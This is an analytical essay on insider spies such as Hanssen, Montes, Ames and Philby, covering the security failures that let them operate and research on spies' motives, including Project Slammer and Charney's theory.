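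Outside work, Hanssen seemed very unlikely to help Moscow. He had a wife and six children, went to mass every day, belonged to the conservative Catholic organisation Opus Dei, and held strongly anti-communist views. He didn't gamble or take drugs, and unlike Ames, whose colleagues had seen his drinking and his Jaguar, he didn't drink heavily or show off his money.

Hanssen kept up to $100,000 of KGB cash at a time in a gym bag in his bedroom closet. He spent some of it at strip clubs, and in late 1989 he began a year-long relationship with a stripper, to whom he gave a Mercedes and an American Express card. He also paid for her to join him in Hong Kong, where he was inspecting the FBI's office. He spent much of the rest on things any well-paid father might buy, such as school fees, cars and a house extension, and he explained the spending with stories of family wealth and good investments.

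Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, grew suspicious of him. In August 1990 Wauck heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other incidents to a supervisor in Chicago. Wauck and the supervisor later gave very different accounts of their conversation, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some enquiries. The supervisor made none, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing on such a report.

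Hanssen's colleagues had direct evidence that he could not be trusted with secrets. He told people in other divisions and agencies about Soviet sources and investigations that they had no need to know about. Soon after returning to the Soviet Analytical Unit, he gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning. His colleagues tried informally to keep secrets from him, and someone reported the lapse with the defector to a supervisor, who took no formal action.

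As a unit chief, Hanssen broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors and read secret files about Soviet cases. Then he got nervous and reported what he had done, presenting it as a demonstration of a weakness in the FBI's security, and nobody questioned the story. He also told British intelligence about a sensitive FBI investigation after his managers had decided not to. At the State Department he tried to install a password-cracking program, and when technicians found it, he claimed he needed it to connect a colour printer.

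None of these breaches was recorded in his personnel or security file. They showed that he was unfit to handle secrets, though they did not prove that he was a spy, since a careless or boastful agent might have done most of the same things. The FBI could have cut off his access for unfitness alone, and so prevented a great deal of harm without ever working out that he was disloyal.

### A security programme based on trust

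Before 2001 the FBI chose its agents carefully and then relied on them to stay loyal. It never gave Hanssen a polygraph or asked him for a detailed statement of his finances. It reinvestigated his background only once in his 25 years there, two decades after he joined. The investigators could not see his personnel file, security file or credit reports, did not interview him, and spoke mainly to people he had suggested. They still found warning signs about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody followed up.

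The computer system could record each user's searches, but the FBI examined those records only after an allegation against someone. Hanssen could therefore search repeatedly for his own name, his home address and the sites of his dead drops. Curiosity might explain an agent's searches for his own name, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for also searching for the drop sites, such as a particular footbridge.

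After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests. The FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared the tests would wrongly flag loyal agents. Their worry was reasonable, and a test might not have exposed Hanssen anyway, since Ames had passed two while he was spying. The case for examining Hanssen's finances was stronger, because he had deposited thousands of dollars of KGB cash in a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

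Hanssen told investigators that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him more than any other measure, and that he would never have spied if he had thought he was very likely to be caught. A convicted spy has reasons to blame his employer, and investigators disbelieved some of his other statements. But his claim about being caught fits his conduct, because he stopped in 1991 just as the danger of exposure grew.

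The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General rejected the popular idea that Hanssen lasted so long because he was a "master spy". He took some real precautions, most importantly hiding his name from the Russians. But he also used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB, set up an FBI camera on a site he used for exchanges with the GRU, and suggested that the KGB recruit his best friend. Competent security checks could have caught him on several occasions. His 21 years of spying therefore show how long a careless spy can last when almost nobody is checking, but they are little guide to how long a careful spy would last if the employer did check.

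### The search for the wrong man

The FBI had looked into reports of Soviet moles in its ranks before Hanssen did any serious damage. In late 1986, it apparently learned for the first time of losses he had helped cause, when it heard that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov. It set up a six-person group, but the bureau had controlled its documents so poorly that the group could not work out who in the FBI had known about the two men. The group investigated nobody, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not explained how the Soviets had discovered the sources.

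Later studies also failed to identify Hanssen. One worked through old allegations in chronological order, had only reached the 1960s by late 1988, and ended the next summer. Another examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely cause, although Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones. The joint team that found Ames made a list of about forty CIA employees but no similar list for the FBI.

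After Ames's arrest, the FBI put enormous effort into finding the remaining mole and soon settled on a CIA officer. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considered him an understandable first choice given the information available. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence of espionage, but the squad running it became convinced of his guilt anyway. Some of his behaviour was ambiguous or suspicious, and the FBI also believed it had identified him through an objective, scientific process.

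Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts, but they deferred to the squad. In a 70-page report to the Justice Department, the FBI described the officer as an important KGB mole and asked whether prosecutors could charge him, without mentioning those doubts. The officer was innocent, and the FBI later cleared him.

FBI investigations in these years led to the espionage conviction of one of its own agents, Earl Pitts. But in its search for the mole who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau was reluctant to suspect its own employees unless a lead pointed to a specific person, much as the CIA had been before it caught Ames.

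In the spring of 1999, Hanssen found documents about the investigation in the computer system, where staff had put them by mistake. Within a day he had the suspect's name, and he decided to warn the Russians to "save" the man. His concern for an innocent officer led him to betray the FBI again, though his debts and craving for excitement also played a part.

In late 2000 the FBI identified Hanssen as the mole from information it received, rather than through its investigators' own reasoning. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General did not reveal who supplied the information. The evidence Pluta listed included KGB files, a recording of a 1986 telephone call between the mole and a KGB officer, and the plastic wrapping from one of the mole's packages. The recording and wrapping mattered because Hanssen had kept his name from his handlers, so investigators could not simply find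 it in the KGB's files.

The FBI brought Hanssen back to headquarters in January 2001 by offering him a senior computer security job, so that it could watch him more closely. Agents arrested him five weeks later at a park in Vienna, Virginia, where he had gone to leave a package of secrets, according to the FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* (2001). *Statement of FBI Director Louis J. Freeh* presented the arrest as the direct result of years of joint work with the CIA. That description was flattering, because the search had focused on a loyal CIA officer for most of those years.

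### What the FBI had changed by 2007

In 2003 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations and urged the FBI to replace trust with deterrence and detection. Deterrence would make employees expect to be noticed if they spied, and detection would give the FBI a way to notice them. Neither required managers to think any particular agent was disloyal.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), found that the FBI had made significant progress on most of the recommendations but had still not fully carried out some of the most important. For instance, the FBI created a unit in 2002 to look for moles in its own ranks, but also gave it two other programmes to run. For several years the bureau resisted making the search for moles the unit's only task, and it agreed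 only in response to the follow-up.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported that the number of people subject to periodic and random polygraph tests rose from 550 to 18,384 between 2001 and 2005. The FBI had also improved the security of its computer system and begun to require regular reviews of staff on loan to other agencies. But it had no fully working central store of damaging information about employees, and it had not found a way to stop people from walking out with secret papers.

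In 2005, to reduce a backlog, the FBI adopted new federal standards for reinvestigations that no longer required interviews with neighbours and references unless something else had raised concern. Before interviewing an employee, security officers usually reviewed only a questionnaire that the employee had filled in. The Fox News article *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* quoted an FBI assistant director who promised to carry out the remaining measures but gave no date.

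Meanwhile, a new case had tested the reforms. Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst who joined the FBI in 2004, took 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines from its computers and sent them to current and former Philippine officials. He had passed a polygraph before he started. His credit report showed large debts and a recent substantial payment, which the FBI did not look into.

That November, a colleague walking past Aragoncillo's desk saw that he had searched the case files for "Philippines" and "corruption", although his group worked on terrorism. She reported it the same day and mentioned that people had become more careful since Hanssen. The security officer doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and he thought a guilty man would not be so open. The FBI arrested Aragoncillo ten months later.

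## What changes when the spy is an outstanding employee?

Ames was a poor officer and Hanssen a mediocre one, so a stricter employer could have removed either man without suspecting him of spying. Ana Montes would have been much harder to remove that way. She spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses intelligence for the Defense Secretary and the military chiefs, while becoming the agency's leading expert on the country.

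The main public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Its investigators went through more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed 78 current and former officials, as well as Montes herself. Large parts of the published version are redacted, especially on the search for her.

### Recruited before she applied

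Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in 1979 and became a paralegal who handled requests for government records. An FBI background check in 1980 was entirely favourable. From 1982 she also studied at Johns Hopkins University, where she grew angry about American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government.

In the summer of 1984 a fellow student, who was secretly working for Cuban intelligence, offered to introduce Montes to friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated. That December, over dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence officer, she agreed without hesitation to help. In March 1985 she traveled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague.

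Montes's job at the Justice Department gave her only narrow and mostly historical secrets, so she looked for a job with better access. She applied to the DIA in June 1985 and was already a Cuban spy when she started work there on 30 September. She always insisted that applying was her own idea. But during plea negotiations in 2002, her lawyer told the government that the Cubans had wanted her to apply to the DIA and had helped with the application.

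Montes knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not give applicants a polygraph test. The agency had one good chance to get rid of her, when a background investigation completed nine months after she started raised doubts about her honesty. Security staff suggested that the personnel office consider dismissing her, since she was still on probation. Officials could not agree whether she was a security problem or a personnel problem, and nobody took formal action.

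At her reinvestigation in 1991, Montes admitted that an embarrassing incident she had dated to 1979 really happened in 1982, when she was a federal employee. It also came out that she had claimed a master's degree before she received it in 1988. The official who reviewed the file noted her tendency to "twist the truth" but thought the deception too old to act on. The next year Montes used privacy law to request her security file, photographed the investigators' reports and gave them to the Cubans.

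Even Montes left some signs. They were evidence that she would lie to get a job, but many loyal people have done the same, and five colleagues and supervisors had just spoken well of her.

### A spy who carried nothing out

Montes won three promotions in about her first three years at the DIA, and by the early 1990s she regularly got the highest marks in her appraisals. Her managers gave her the difficult jobs. She worked on El Salvador, then Nicaragua, and from February 1993 Cuba, the assignment she had been seeking. George Tenet, then the deputy head of American intelligence, presented her with one of the highest awards its director could give.

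Many Defense Department officials called her "Ms. Cuba", but analysts at other agencies rated her lower and found her rigid. Colleagues nicknamed her "la otra", the outsider, because she avoided office parties and rarely left her desk. None of this looked like disloyalty, and a manager could easily have taken her staying at her desk as a sign of dedication.

She was just as disciplined in her spying. DIA guards searched bags at random, so she never took classified papers out of the building. Instead, she memorised reports at her desk and wrote notes from memory. An unnamed counterintelligence official quoted in the news story *Cuban Spy Damage* credited her with an "almost photographic memory". She assumed the agency might be monitoring her computer and searched only for things a Cuba analyst would need. She also told the Cubans that she would not go after secrets outside her own work.

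From about January 1986 until late 1998, Montes met her handlers in restaurants around Washington every two or three weeks, usually at weekends. Lapp, an FBI agent who worked on the case, described these meetings in OnCuba News' *Heroes, moles and villains* as a man and a woman having a long Sunday lunch in a Chinese restaurant. If Montes kept to that schedule for all 13 years, she met her handlers between 225 and 340 times. By comparison, Hanssen sent the KGB and its successor 49 packages and letters in his whole career.

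Montes would have been harder to catch at work than Hanssen because she read only the files her job required. At the office she spied by doing her job, so no record of her searches would have distinguished her spying from her work.

Montes also took no money for spying, so she had no unexplained wealth of the kind that gave Ames away. She still did severe damage. Michelle Van Cleave, the former head of US counterintelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised every American programme for collecting intelligence on Cuba, according to the Center for Free Cuba's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*. The centre campaigns against the Cuban government, but here it was quoting the public record rather than giving its own estimate.

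### Did she slant her analysis?

If an analyst secretly favours Cuba, whether her ordinary work is loyal depends partly on whether she tells US officials what the evidence shows or what the Cuban government wants them to believe.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reviewed security rather than the quality of Montes's reports, and on their quality it gives her own account. She said she tried very hard not to say or write anything she could not support with the available intelligence. The Washington Times (2003) reported that she also told her debriefers she had not slanted her reports. A senior official told the newspaper that everything she had helped to write was being checked in a separate damage assessment. There was some reason for concern, because agency officials had complained for years that the DIA made Cuba look harmless. The government finished the assessment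 in January 2005, but most of it remains secret.

Montes's best-known work includes her contribution to a 1998 Pentagon report that called Cuba's military threat "negligible". The Lexington Institute's *"True Believer" Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* pointed out that the government had not updated the report after her arrest, although a more alarming one would have suited the Bush administration. This indirectly suggests that the report's main conclusion did not depend on her. It does not rule out subtler slanting, such as leaving out awkward evidence, and officials may leave an old report alone for many reasons.

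Cuba wanted Washington to think it was weak and defensive, and it may well have been both. If so, Montes could serve Cuba and the DIA with the same honest assessment. She would still count as a selective betrayer, but her accuracy would reveal little about her loyalty, because she would rarely have had to choose between Cuba and the DIA.

### The colleague who reported her

On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to question a delegation from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank. The delegation, which included retired US officers, had just visited Cuba. Shortly after the attack, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame.

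A DIA colleague suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged the events to influence American opinion, and that Montes had helped. He knew that she opposed US policy on Cuba. He had heard that she took a phone call while working on the crisis at the Pentagon, became agitated and left early. He reported his concerns in April.

A DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November, seven months later. Montes first thought it was a routine interview for her reinvestigation, and she relaxed when she realised it was about the shooting. Other officials confirmed her account of the meeting with the delegation. The investigator could not substantiate the allegation, and Montes's concurrent reinvestigation raised no concerns. In May 1997 the DIA gave her access to another highly restricted programme.

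The investigator's decision was reasonable on the evidence he had. Arranging such meetings was normal for a Cuba analyst, and the story about the phone call was second-hand. The colleague correctly suspected that Montes was a spy, but nobody has publicly shown that he was right about the shooting. His report would have been more useful if someone had treated it as a reason to look at her whole record, including the lies she had admitted in 1991.

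The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General mentions another warning about Montes, most of which is redacted. The DIA investigator who followed it up traced it to an employee on loan to the FBI who "simply did not care for Montes". Dislike is a good reason to check a claim carefully, but the claim may still be true.

### How investigators found her

By April 1998 the FBI and other agencies were looking for an unidentified Cuban spy in American intelligence. As in the search for Hanssen, investigators at first thought the spy probably worked for the CIA. They knew that the person had some connection with travel to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the military routinely destroyed some of the flight records after six months. The Defense Department was on the FBI's list of places to look, but agents had not yet reached it.

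In September 2000 the DIA's investigators began to focus on Montes. One of them, Scott Carmichael, had interviewed her in 1996 and recognised her name among employees who had travelled to the base. So the colleague's report did help, more than four years after he made it. The DIA met the FBI on 13 October to present its evidence. The DIA had no written procedure for such cases and had relied on informal contacts. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General thought this might have delayed the FBI's decision to treat her as the suspect.

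After that, the agencies worked together unusually well. FBI agents arrested Montes at her office on 21 September 2001. In March 2002 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage, and that October she received a 25-year sentence. She left prison in January 2023.

After Montes was caught, a Defense Department counterintelligence official said that "we only really catch the dumb spies" and that they had caught her by luck. The claim about luck is easier to believe than the first claim, which nobody can check because the clever spies who escaped are missing from the record.

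### Kim Philby and the power to decide what is true

Kim Philby had an even better position than Montes. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, as a young Cambridge graduate, and he joined the British foreign intelligence service, MI6, in 1940. His wartime work against German intelligence was good, and it did not harm Soviet interests, because from 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union were fighting the same enemy. For a time, his Soviet controllers even suspected he was really working for the British.

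In 1944 Philby, a Soviet spy, became head of the MI6 section responsible for countering Soviet intelligence. He could give away operations, as Ames did, but he could also influence which warnings MI6 believed and how quickly it acted on them.

The most famous example came in 1945. Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to name Soviet spies in Britain, including the head of a counterintelligence section in London. The offer reached Philby, who warned Moscow, arranged to handle the matter himself and took about three weeks to get to Istanbul. By then the Soviets had taken Volkov back to the Soviet Union.

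Philby received an honour the following year and went to Washington in 1949 as the link between MI6 and American intelligence. In 1951 two fellow spies, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow. Philby came under suspicion and had to leave MI6. Many of his former colleagues refused to believe he was guilty. In 1955 the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he had no reason to think Philby had betrayed his country. MI6 later used Philby again as a source in Beirut, and he fled to Moscow in 1963.

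### Two more recent cases

Victor Manuel Rocha served on the National Security Council staff, which advises the president, in 1994 and 1995, and was US ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. He worked for Cuba throughout. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged with Secretly Acting* alleged that he had sought government posts that would give him access to secrets. He joined the State Department in 1981, and prosecutors dated his work for Cuba from the same year, according to Salomon and Mustian's *Former US ambassador sentenced to 15 years in prison*.

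The FBI caught Rocha only two decades after he left the State Department, when he talked about his work for Cuba to an undercover agent posing as a Cuban contact. In April 2024 he pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of Cuba and received the maximum sentence of 15 years, according to the Justice Department. He also had to pay a $500,000 fine and tell the government what he had done for the Cubans, the German broadcaster DW reported. The public still knows little about which secrets he passed on. His rank shows that his employers thought well of him, but there is too little evidence to say whether he also influenced American policy in Cuba's favour.

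Nathan Laatsch joined the DIA in 2019 as a computer specialist and worked with its Insider Threat Division, which looks for disloyal employees, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, criticising the Trump administration and offering secrets. The country was Germany, according to a Washington Post report cited by ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances.

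The FBI heard about Laatsch's offer and sent an undercover agent to deal with him. Laatsch copied classified information at work and left it for the agent, whom he took for a foreign official. The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reported that he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. By early October there was no public report of a sentence.

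His job had presumably taught him a lot about how the DIA watched its staff, but that knowledge did not help him, because he still had to find a buyer and he exposed himself as soon as he tried.

### Those who joined to betray and those who turned later

| Person | When the betrayal began | Who made the first approach |
|---|---|---|
| Philby | Six years before joining MI6 | Soviet intelligence |
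| Montes | Nine months before joining the DIA | A fellow student working for Cuba |
| Rocha | The year he joined the State Department | Not clear from the public record |
| Hanssen | Almost four years after joining the FBI | Hanssen |
| Laatsch | Five or six years after joining the DIA | Laatsch |
| Ames | About 23 years after joining the CIA full-time | Ames |

Ames did some real service before he turned, whereas Montes never had an honest period at the DIA. Her work there may have been accurate and useful, but from the beginning it also kept her close to the secrets she wanted. The contrast with Ames is not complete, since she worked at the Justice Department for about five years before the Cubans recruited her.

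When an employee turns spy after being hired, a reinvestigation may pick up new contacts, new habits or new money, such as Ames's bank deposits. Someone who joins as a spy may not change at all. When investigators compared Montes in 1991 with the woman the DIA had hired, for example, they found the same hard-working analyst.

On the other hand, a spy who turns later usually has to contact a foreign government while the employer is already watching. Laatsch failed at this step, and Hanssen nearly did in 1993. Montes had made her contacts before the DIA had any reason to watch her. She was most vulnerable when she applied and had to describe her past.

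For that reason, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General recommended polygraph tests before employment for every DIA job requiring access to top secret material. It cited four other spies who would not have applied for a job that required one. The test may deter some people, but it is weak at detecting those who apply anyway. Montes, like Ames, passed a polygraph while she was spying.

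### Why good work brings access and protection

Employers give their best people the most important work, which in intelligence comes with access to more secrets. Montes gained access by doing her job well. Her success on Central America led to the Cuba post, and because she knew Cuba well, she was called to the Pentagon during the 1996 crisis and into meetings with other agencies. In November 2000, a month after the DIA took its suspicions to the FBI, the National Intelligence Council accepted her for a research fellowship. The council writes assessments for the president's senior advisers, and she would have been the first DIA employee in the programme.

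A good reputation also changes how colleagues interpret odd behaviour. One of Montes's supervisors knew her politics leaned left but never doubted her loyalty. Another approved of her going to outside meetings on Cuba because hearing different views "makes a person a better analyst". That is generally true, but the same meetings might have looked stranger if a lazy analyst with no interest in the subject had attended them.

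If a manager removes a bad employee on a false suspicion, the office may not suffer much, but if he removes his best analyst, he loses her work and has to explain himself to the people who gave her awards. The colleague who accuses her may also look jealous. So it can be sensible to demand stronger evidence before acting against an outstanding employee, even though she can do more harm if the suspicion is true.

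Quiet checks avoid some of these problems, but they become harder once an employer has a real suspect. In August 2001 Defense Department officials wanted to reduce Montes's access without alerting her, which was awkward because everyone expected her to receive more responsibility. After the attacks of 11 September she was due to join a team that would support the coming war in Afghanistan. The FBI wanted more time because it hoped she would lead it to other Cuban spies, but the DIA's director wanted the matter settled before the bombing began. Agents arrested her ten days after the attacks.

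## Why did they betray, and how did they live with both roles?

Ames, Hanssen and Montes each spent years doing ordinary work for the employer they were betraying. Their reasons for doing that work affect how much we can infer from it. An employee who works well only to stay close to secrets will stop when it no longer helps him, while one who believes in most of his job might keep doing it well with nobody watching.

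### Three ways to read the good work

The good work may have been cover. If so, we would expect a spy to put the most effort into the work his managers can see. His work should stay steady or improve once he starts spying, and he should put less effort into it when a good reputation no longer helps him.

The spy's good work may instead have been sincere, with the betrayal as an exception. If so, we would expect the good work to have begun before the betrayal and continued where nobody checked it. We would also expect the betrayal to have had a particular cause, such as a debt, and the spy to have tried to limit it, felt guilty or stopped.

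Or the spy may have cared about neither side and done his work simply because it was his job. If so, we would expect the quality of his work to have depended on how much each task interested him, and to have been about the same before and after he turned. We would also expect him to have felt little guilt about the people he harmed and little devotion to the government that paid him.

A person can also move from one of these attitudes to another over a career, or hold two of them at once.

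### Ames and the swindle that grew

In August 1994, while serving his life sentence, Ames explained himself to Senator Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He said he had first thought of spying between December 1984 and February 1985, during his divorce. His separation agreement required him to pay his wife $12,600 in instalments and to settle $33,350 of credit card bills and other debts. The total, $45,950, was close to the $50,000 he then asked the KGB for. But he also told DeConcini that he had been overreacting and that his position was not truly desperate.

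Ames called his April 1985 plan "a scam to get money from the KGB". He thought the information he was offering was almost worthless, and as he described it, he was cheating the Soviets rather than the CIA. The plan also had a definite cause and a limit, so taken alone it resembles an exception in an otherwise loyal career.

After he collected the money on 17 May, Ames thought he was done. Then, he said, he realised that he had crossed a line and could never step back. He compared the next four weeks to sleepwalking, though he also remembered being sure there was "as much money as I could ever use". On 13 June he handed over names without being asked, partly to remove the sources who could expose him.

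So within two months his motive had changed from paying his debts to protecting himself and getting rich. The small betrayal gave him a reason for the large one, because anyone in the KGB who secretly worked for the Americans was now a danger to him. The shock of mid-May might have led an officer who was loyal in everything else to confess.

He also may never have meant to stop at one payment. He told FBI investigators that he had left his first message open-ended so that the KGB would expect more from him.

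Ames looks more like a man indifferent to his job than one who used good work as cover for spying. He took his first full-time CIA job to pay his way through university, and he thought about leaving after his failure in Ankara and again after he lost the briefcase in New York. His good work in New York may well have been sincere, since he had nothing to hide yet. But the quality of his work had declined before he began to spy, and a man who relied on good work as cover would hardly have let his colleagues in Rome see him drunk so often.

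### Hanssen's "addiction"

The Justice Department's Inspector General found no single reason for Hanssen's first approach to the GRU in 1979. The Inspector General listed low self-esteem, a wish to show he was cleverer than others, weak moral restraints, a feeling that he was above the law, a desire for money, and a conviction that he could "get away with it". Spying had also fascinated him since he was young. He loved James Bond films, collected things he associated with espionage, such as a Walther PPK pistol and a Leica camera, and opened a Swiss bank account. The Inspector General thought the flaws he brought to the FBI probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there.

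Hanssen called his obsession with espionage an "addiction". The word fits his returns to spying in 1985, 1993 and 1999 better than it fits the long gaps, though people do relapse into addictions after long breaks. A convicted man also has an obvious reason to use the word, since it suggests that he could not help himself.

Money mattered more to Hanssen at some times than at others. In 1985 he had better secrets to sell than before and could ask a high price for them. On the day of his failed approach to the GRU in July 1993, he asked his mother for $10,000, though he later denied approaching the Russians for money. He said he "felt pity" for the GRU because it was still using double agents he had already exposed to the KGB. His father had died the day before the approach, and Hanssen claimed not to remember that the two events were so close together.

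By 1999 his finances were worse than ever. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, but she had since told him she was running out of money. He aimed to get about $100,000 from the Russians, which he thought would keep him solvent until he retired.

The best evidence that part of Hanssen was sincere is his confessions to priests, which were useless as cover because his colleagues would never hear about them. He also said that after the first confession, in 1981, he donated $1,000 several times to a charity of Mother Teresa's. But he made that confession only after his wife had caught him, and he played down to her what he had done. The Inspector General also doubted that he stopped in 1991 because of guilt. Any guilt he felt never led him to tell the FBI which sources he had exposed.

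At work, Hanssen put effort into what interested him, mainly computers and analysis, and neglected the rest. During his years at the State Department, he was idle and unsupervised. A sincere agent would probably have looked for more to do. A spy using his work as cover would have had no reason to, because there was nobody there to impress, and neither would a man who did not care about the job.

### Montes and her conscience

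Montes told the court in October 2002 that she had "obeyed my conscience rather than the law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Spy Gets 25 Years*. She called American policy towards Cuba cruel and unfair, and said she had felt morally obliged to help the island defend itself. The judge replied that if she could not love her country, she should at least do it no wrong.

The speech alone proves little, because her plea bargain had largely settled the sentence and she risked almost nothing by being defiant. But as far as anyone has alleged, Cuba paid her only minor expenses, and 16 years of dangerous unpaid work is hard to explain without some belief in the cause. She also kept to her story: about a decade later, Popkin (2013), in the Washington Post Magazine, quoted a letter from prison in which she told a relative that some things were worth going to prison for.

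Belief alone did not make her a spy, since she admitted to investigators that she had not thought of doing anything until the Cubans approached her. CIA analysts wrote in a secret profile that the Cubans had flattered her into thinking they badly needed her help. The analysts traced her hatred of overbearing power to her father, an army doctor who beat his children. But her childhood cannot fully explain her spying, because her sister Lucy remembered the same beatings and became an FBI translator who helped expose a ring of Cuban spies. Their brother Tito became an FBI agent.

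Montes found the double life lonely because she could confide only in her handlers. Their company was enough at first, but after the FBI uncovered the spy ring in 1998, they refused to contact her for months. She had crying spells, panic attacks and insomnia, and started taking antidepressants. She wore gloves to drive and at times ate only plain boiled potatoes, but she still excelled at her job at the DIA.

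She told investigators that something that gave her fulfilment had disappeared, meaning her contact with Cuba. Her continued success at the DIA was apparently no substitute. Together with her reason for joining the agency, this suggests that the best explanation of her good work is that it was cover for her spying, though that may not be the whole explanation. When she took the job, she told a friend that she wanted to be part of the political action, and she may have enjoyed being an expert on Cuba regardless of which government she was informing.

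### What convicted spies told Project Slammer

Three people are too few to show how spies usually think about their jobs. Project Slammer, a joint study by American intelligence agencies, was larger. Between 1985 and 1998, a team of psychologists, psychiatrists, federal agents and other specialists interviewed 45 convicted spies for an average of 14 hours each, according to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*. The team also interviewed 38 relatives, colleagues and other associates of 26 of the spies. Hanssen and Montes cannot have been among the 45, because the FBI did not arrest them until 2001.

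The CIA has released the original research proposal, *Understanding Espionage* (2010). The Air Force major who wrote it took the method from FBI specialists who had learned about serial murderers by asking them about their crimes. He wanted to interview only spies who had exhausted their appeals, and wanted the government to promise them immunity from further prosecution. The interviewers would give the spies psychological tests and, where possible, compare the results with those from their original screening.

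The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer Interim Report* (1990) described how a typical subject saw himself when he began to spy. He thought he was special and deserved better than he had. He did not think he was a bad person, and he saw espionage as a victimless crime and the only easy way out of his troubles. He also considered his job performance separate from his spying, and did not believe the spying really cancelled out his contribution.

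That last belief is close to the idea of an employee who is sincere in everything but one area. Nothing in the findings suggests that these men saw their daily work as a performance for their managers. But a man who wants to think well of himself has good reason to keep his spying separate from his job, so the belief is better evidence of how spies justify themselves than of why they did their ordinary work. The Intelligence Community Staff also found that they felt remorse only after arrest, and mostly about their own distress and the pain they had caused their families.

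The subjects were anxious when they first dealt with a foreign service, and some were also thrilled. The double life later became much easier to bear, but some eventually found it stressful and broke off contact, as Hanssen did. Some considered turning themselves in but saw no way to do so without heavy punishment.

These early findings came only from men, most of whom had volunteered to spy, so they are a poor guide to Montes. The project also had no matching group of loyal employees for comparison, and many loyal officers probably feel special and undervalued too. MITRE, a research organisation that later analysed the interviews, compared the spies with national averages but still needed money to collect data on people it could assume were loyal.

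### Charney's theory of personal failure

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Virginia, spent much longer with far fewer spies. He worked for the defence of three men, whom the website NOIR for USA names as Hanssen, the FBI agent Earl Pitts and the Air Force sergeant Brian Regan. Charney wrote in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010) that he could see each of them for up to two hours a week over a year.

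Charney's theory is that people spy because of "an intolerable sense of personal failure", a phrase Rosen quoted in *The Foxhole*. He puts less weight on money, sex and ideology. He told CBS News that what matters is what a man thinks of his own life and success, so someone with a good career could still feel that he had failed. Charney speaks of men because he estimates that they make up about 95 per cent of spies.

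Charney also divides a spy's life into stages, listed in NOIR for USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*. Stress builds to a crisis, and the insider turns to spying. He soon feels remorse, but goes on to an active spying career with one or more dormant periods, until he is arrested and broods in jail. Ames fits the early stages well, because in early 1985 he had debts, a failed marriage and a stalled career. Hanssen fits the dormant periods. Montes fits badly, since by 1984 she was doing well at work and studying at a leading university, and her anger was political.

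Charney and the Inspector General disagree about why people like Hanssen become spies. Charney holds that life makes people into spies, often through bad luck, and that no personality type predicts who will become one. The Inspector General gave more weight to the personality Hanssen already had when he joined the FBI. The two views are closer than they look, because Hanssen's life before the FBI included emotional abuse by his father.

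A more serious difficulty is that if each man decides for himself what counts as failure, it is hard to imagine a spy who would disprove the theory. Almost anyone can name something he considers a failure, especially a man facing life in prison. Charney also believes the three men cooperated partly because he was working for their side. Working for their side gave him unusual access, but it also gave the men a reason to tell him a sympathetic story.

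### Why a spy's own account is weak evidence

Most of these explanations depend on what spies said after their arrest, sometimes many years after the events, when they had sentences and reputations to think about. Project Slammer's planners expected some prisoners to mislead them and hoped to check the stories with wives, friends and co-workers. A wife can confirm that her husband was short of money but not what he felt when he wrote a good report, which he may not know himself. Ames told DeConcini that his own conduct between May and June 1985 still puzzled him.

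Some accounts also contradict each other. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017), published in a CIA journal, quotes a July 1994 interview in which Ames told the New York Times that the KGB's arrests had amazed him, and that he would have withheld the names or sold them one by one if he had expected the arrests. Yet Ames had also admitted that he wanted some of the sources he named out of the way. The speed of the arrests may have surprised him, but he can hardly have expected the KGB to leave the men in their jobs.

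Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer arrested in 1996 for spying for Russia, wrote from prison that he had never acted out of greed, but because his children and his future were under threat. While serving his sentence, he persuaded his youngest son to collect more than $47,000 for him from Russian officials, and the FBI arrested the son as well.

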